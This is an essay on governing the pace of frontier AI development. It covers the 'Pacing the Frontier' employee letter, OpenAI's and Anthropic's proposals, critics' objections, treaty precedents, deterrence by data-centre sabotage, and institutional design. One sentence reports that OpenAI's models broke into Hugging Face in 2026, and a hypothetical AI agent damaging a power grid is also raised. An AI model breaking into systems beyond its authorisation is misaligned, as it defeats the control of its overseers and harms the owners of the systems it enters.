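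Under OpenAI's plan, the center could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The federal law would also override state laws on the same risks. The plan would therefore give the public more information about the pace of AI without giving any American authority the power to change it.

A few days later OpenAI went further when Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. The week before, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause.

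In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask anyone to slow down now, and they didn't specify what the tools should be or who should decide when to use them.

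The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the page. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival. Dario Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing, and quoted an estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. These shares are small, but the signatories include many of the most senior researchers.

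The signatories also disagree with each other. In comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google says that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but that a planned approach is better than panic after a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would rather the labs design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in. The letter is good evidence that senior people in the industry are worried about speed, but not that all 1,300 signatories support a treaty.

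### What critics say about the request

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, replied to the letter, "They could just stop", The Next Web reported. The signatories had already said that competitors would carry on. In Gan's model of the race, restraint by one firm achieved far less than a common rule, which partly supports the signatories. But a worried company can do a lot without stopping. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but points out that his concern has not been enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

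Other critics suspect the companies of wanting rules that keep newcomers out. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, has repeatedly accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", according to Fortune (2026). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. That charge applies less well to the July letter, which does not mention antitrust and came before the September request. But a letter this vague could later support a rule that suits its signatories. A useful test of any such rule would be whether it burdens the leading companies more than it burdens everyone else.

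Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks the letter is too weak. He argues that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2 percent or a 90 percent chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising its benefits for commuters. thezvi replies that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures. This may be right, but it also means nobody knows how many signatories would support an actual limit.

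The criticism that matters most for an international regime comes from China, which has called the pacing campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A slowdown proposed by companies in the leading country can easily look like an attempt to preserve that country's lead. OpenAI's blueprint makes this suspicion harder to dismiss, because it also urges Washington to tighten export controls and protect America's advantage in computing power.

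### Whether voluntary rules lead to binding ones

People who would start with standards for firms expect these to become law. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes the usual path, in which companies write their own policies and then make joint promises with governments. The practices that work become industry norms, and lawmakers may eventually make them compulsory. Early airlines developed safety practices this way before federal aviation rules existed. An industry norm can have legal effects even before lawmakers act, because courts deciding whether a company was negligent often look at what its more careful competitors do.

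California and New York have already written parts of AI companies' frameworks into law. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to give its September accord legal force too. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws asked the labs to negotiate a verifiable pacing framework together, but not as a replacement for legislation.

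But companies may also act voluntarily to prevent a law. In a study published in 2000, the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that American manufacturers cut toxic emissions faster in states where environmental groups had more members, and where a stricter law was therefore more likely. The companies made these cuts partly to avoid such a law. Companies can also drop a voluntary promise once public attention has moved on. Google promised in 2018, after protests by its employees, not to build AI for weapons, and dropped the promise in 2025.

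Karpf makes a similar objection to Amodei's plan for pacing. Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside every frontier company, as supervisors do in some banks, and has promised to let them into Anthropic now. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who earns less might soon apply for one. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in 2001. The objection is a good argument for making the evaluators compulsory and paying them from a source the company doesn't control. It is a weaker argument against letting them in before a law exists, because lawmakers could learn from what goes wrong.

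All these examples end in domestic law, and a treaty is a further step. The most encouraging precedent is the agreement to protect the ozone layer. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1978, and American manufacturers spent years opposing further limits. In 1986, their trade group came out in favour of an international limit, which would also bind their foreign competitors, because they expected more regulation at home. A voluntary code could not have changed their position. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol the following year.

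Supporters of a treaty can fairly reply that some people expect AI to bring world dominance, which nobody expected of aerosol cans. American AI companies under strict domestic rules would probably lobby for a treaty that bound China. Their lobbying could help persuade Washington, but it would not give Beijing a reason to sign.

### Whether governments will agree before a disaster

Chatham House expects serious cooperation only after a crisis, and history offers many precedents. After a dam collapsed in Austin, Pennsylvania, in 1911 and killed 78 people, the state passed its first dam safety law. Wildeford uses this example to show the danger of waiting for a disaster before regulating AI, since a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to write the law.

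Governments sometimes act before a disaster. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before armies were using them widely. The Montreal Protocol came after scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer but before the public health disaster they feared. These agreements had advantages that a limit on frontier AI lacks. Blinding lasers were not very important to any army, and chemical companies could develop substitutes for CFCs.

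The events of 2026 show how companies and governments may respond to a smaller incident. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Altman said that the company had been forced to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The employees' letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Two months later, Washington and Beijing agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, but they did not limit the speed of development. The breach was only one of several alarming events that year, so it's hard to say how much it contributed to these responses.

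A worse incident might lead the United States and China to sign a treaty, but it could equally make them more hostile to each other. If an AI agent damaged an American power grid and investigators traced the agent to a Chinese laboratory, the president would be under pressure to retaliate and to build something stronger. Either way, it would help if officials had already agreed how to investigate an incident and had a draft limit ready.

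### Waiting for agreement or starting with imperfect rules

Rules written too early can be hard to remove. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that negotiators tend to copy earlier agreements. Targets and timetables passed from a convention on air pollution to the Montreal Protocol, then to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, and they still shape national pledges under the Paris Agreement. A poor choice in the first AI treaty could spread in the same way. Wildeford also warns against rules that do more harm than good, citing American environmental reviews that have delayed clean energy projects for years.

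Anyone who proposes halting AI development for decades also has to accept that some people will die of diseases that faster progress might have cured. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, though Amodei still wants to slow down.

But waiting doesn't keep governments from interfering. In the summer of 2026, the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and released others selectively, with few rules and little transparency (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) predicts more such interference. Nobody has defined pacing well enough to carry it out, and Leicht thinks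 policymakers will turn to a flawed version unless someone does so soon.

The United States might not have to wait for China before slowing its own AI development. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have weaker American models to train on and fewer advances to steal. As tilmanr and Schaeffer pointed out, how much this would help depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on American work.

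Early rules seem easier to defend if they expire or require renegotiation, both of which Cihon and colleagues suggest. Rules that collect information, such as incident reporting, carry the least risk because governments can correct them easily. A low limit on training carries more, because much would be lost if the danger turned out to be small. But MIRI's reply is also persuasive, because governments could repeal a bad limit, though perhaps slowly, but could not reverse a loss of control.

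### Deterrence and a national lead

Deterrence avoids the main difficulty of a treaty because it doesn't require states to sign anything. A government that refused to agree to any limit might still hold back if it expected a rival to wreck its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe possible steps from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, physical strikes. They want states to discuss these steps in advance and build large data centres away from cities.

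The threat works only if a government can find the dangerous project, damage it badly and convince its rival beforehand that it would do so. The government would have to find the project as treaty inspectors do, but without their right to enter buildings. A rival could also spread its work over many sites. Agreeing on what would justify an attack would be very hard, since a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one that answers customers' questions. Rendall and colleagues doubted that a state would attack a nuclear power's AI programme, and rivals who doubt the threat may be more willing to test it.

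A supporter can fairly answer that a treaty needs threats too. Scher and colleagues would allow cyber or military attack as a last resort, and Fudenberg and Koh describe both *Superintelligence Strategy* and the AI Futures Project's plan as ways to sustain cooperation by threatening sabotage. But a treaty would first let a suspected state explain itself and let inspectors investigate. Without a treaty, a false alarm could lead straight to an attack.

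Deterrence is also hard to reconcile with the goal of a decisive lead. If China could reliably sabotage any American bid for dominance, a lead would be worth much less than US officials hope. A lead large enough to overcome Chinese sabotage would give China a strong reason to strike before America achieved it.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what a lead in AI would consist of and how an advantage in models would turn into military domination. Factories, energy and alliances matter as well. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, Bauschard sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it.

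The best argument for a lead is the more modest one that a country that is ahead can negotiate patiently and loses less if talks fail. OpenAI goes further and calls leadership in computing power a "frontier safety strategy". But a lead helps only if whoever has it wants to use it for safety, as Rendall and colleagues argued against Aschenbrenner's similar plan.

### One institution or several

Supporters of an agreement also have to decide whether one organisation should run it. Cihon and colleagues compared central and fragmented governance in other fields, including trade and the environment. They identified costs on both sides:

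| | One central body | Several overlapping bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Power | It can influence even other fields. Environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the World Trade Organization (WTO) | They can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged substitutes for CFCs that turned out to warm the climate |
| Cost of taking part | Members pay for one set of meetings and experts | Poorer countries and charities can't attend everything |
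| Speed and failure | It takes years to create, and if it fails or an industry captures it, everything suffers | Small groups can start sooner, and one failure leaves the others working |
| Membership | Strict rules keep countries out, while weak rules achieve little | A country can join only the parts it accepts |
| Choice of forum | Countries have fewer places to take a dispute | Powerful countries can move an issue to a friendlier body |
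| Coordination | It can keep policies consistent but may suppress new ideas | They may learn to work together, although in trade this took decades |

Cihon and colleagues do not favour either a central body or fragmented governance. In their view, a well-designed central body with a manageable task could be best, but a bad one that governments could not replace would be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Its existence would also give governments an excuse not to build a better one. Cihon and colleagues add that the real obstacle may be geopolitical, in which case a new organisation would only give the same states another place to disagree.

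Several organisations can study AI risks or collect incident reports, because some duplication does little harm. But if two organisations set different limits on training, developers will want to work under the higher one, and each government will support whichever suits its companies. One organisation therefore needs sole authority over the limit, though it could leave everything else to others.

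Klein and Patrick's prediction has been fairly accurate so far. The world now has a scientific report, a European convention, safety institutes, a US–China channel and a proposed compact for the G20. None of them limits how fast anyone may develop frontier AI. Klein and Patrick warned that a regime complex could leave gaps and that the United States and China might set up rival bodies. But a single institution might not have filled this gap either, because both countries would have to accept a limit and neither has done so anywhere.

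### Whether a few can decide for everyone

A bargain between the United States and China would be the quickest route to a common limit, but the two countries have only a little over a fifth of the world's people. OpenAI wants democratic processes to decide the pace of AI, though only about 4 percent of humanity gets a vote in an American election. People in other countries would also live with the consequences of these decisions, including any delay in new medicines.

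Bargains between companies have even weaker authority, since nobody elected their chief executives. The executives also disagree about the danger. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta fear that a small group of gatekeepers will control AI, while Amodei of Anthropic and other supporters of pacing fear that powerful abilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Each fear fits the company's business, since Nvidia sells chips to as many customers as it can and Anthropic keeps its models' weights private. Either fear may still be justified, but these interests are a good reason for someone other than the companies to choose between them.

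Defenders of an agreement among a few countries can argue that it would also protect countries outside it. If the United States and China avoided a catastrophe, Brazil and Nigeria would survive too. They can also argue that inviting 190 governments to the first meeting could delay the agreement for years. Cihon and colleagues report that in trade talks, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to complete the round that began in 1986.

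Nuclear agreements suggest that countries that didn't negotiate an agreement will often join later if they get something in return. Three governments negotiated the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and more than a hundred eventually joined. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, but commits them to negotiate disarmament and promises the other members help with nuclear energy. Nearly every country accepted these terms. India refused, objecting that the treaty divided the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, and later built its own nuclear weapons.

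An AI treaty would face the same objection if it let two countries keep the best models and told everyone else to stop. Klein and Patrick note that international discussion has paid more attention to AI's dangers than to its benefits, perhaps because poorer countries have had too little say. A share of those benefits and a vote on later changes to the treaty would give these countries a reason to join. Their consent also matters for security, because a country that stayed out could host data centres that the United States and China had agreed not to build.
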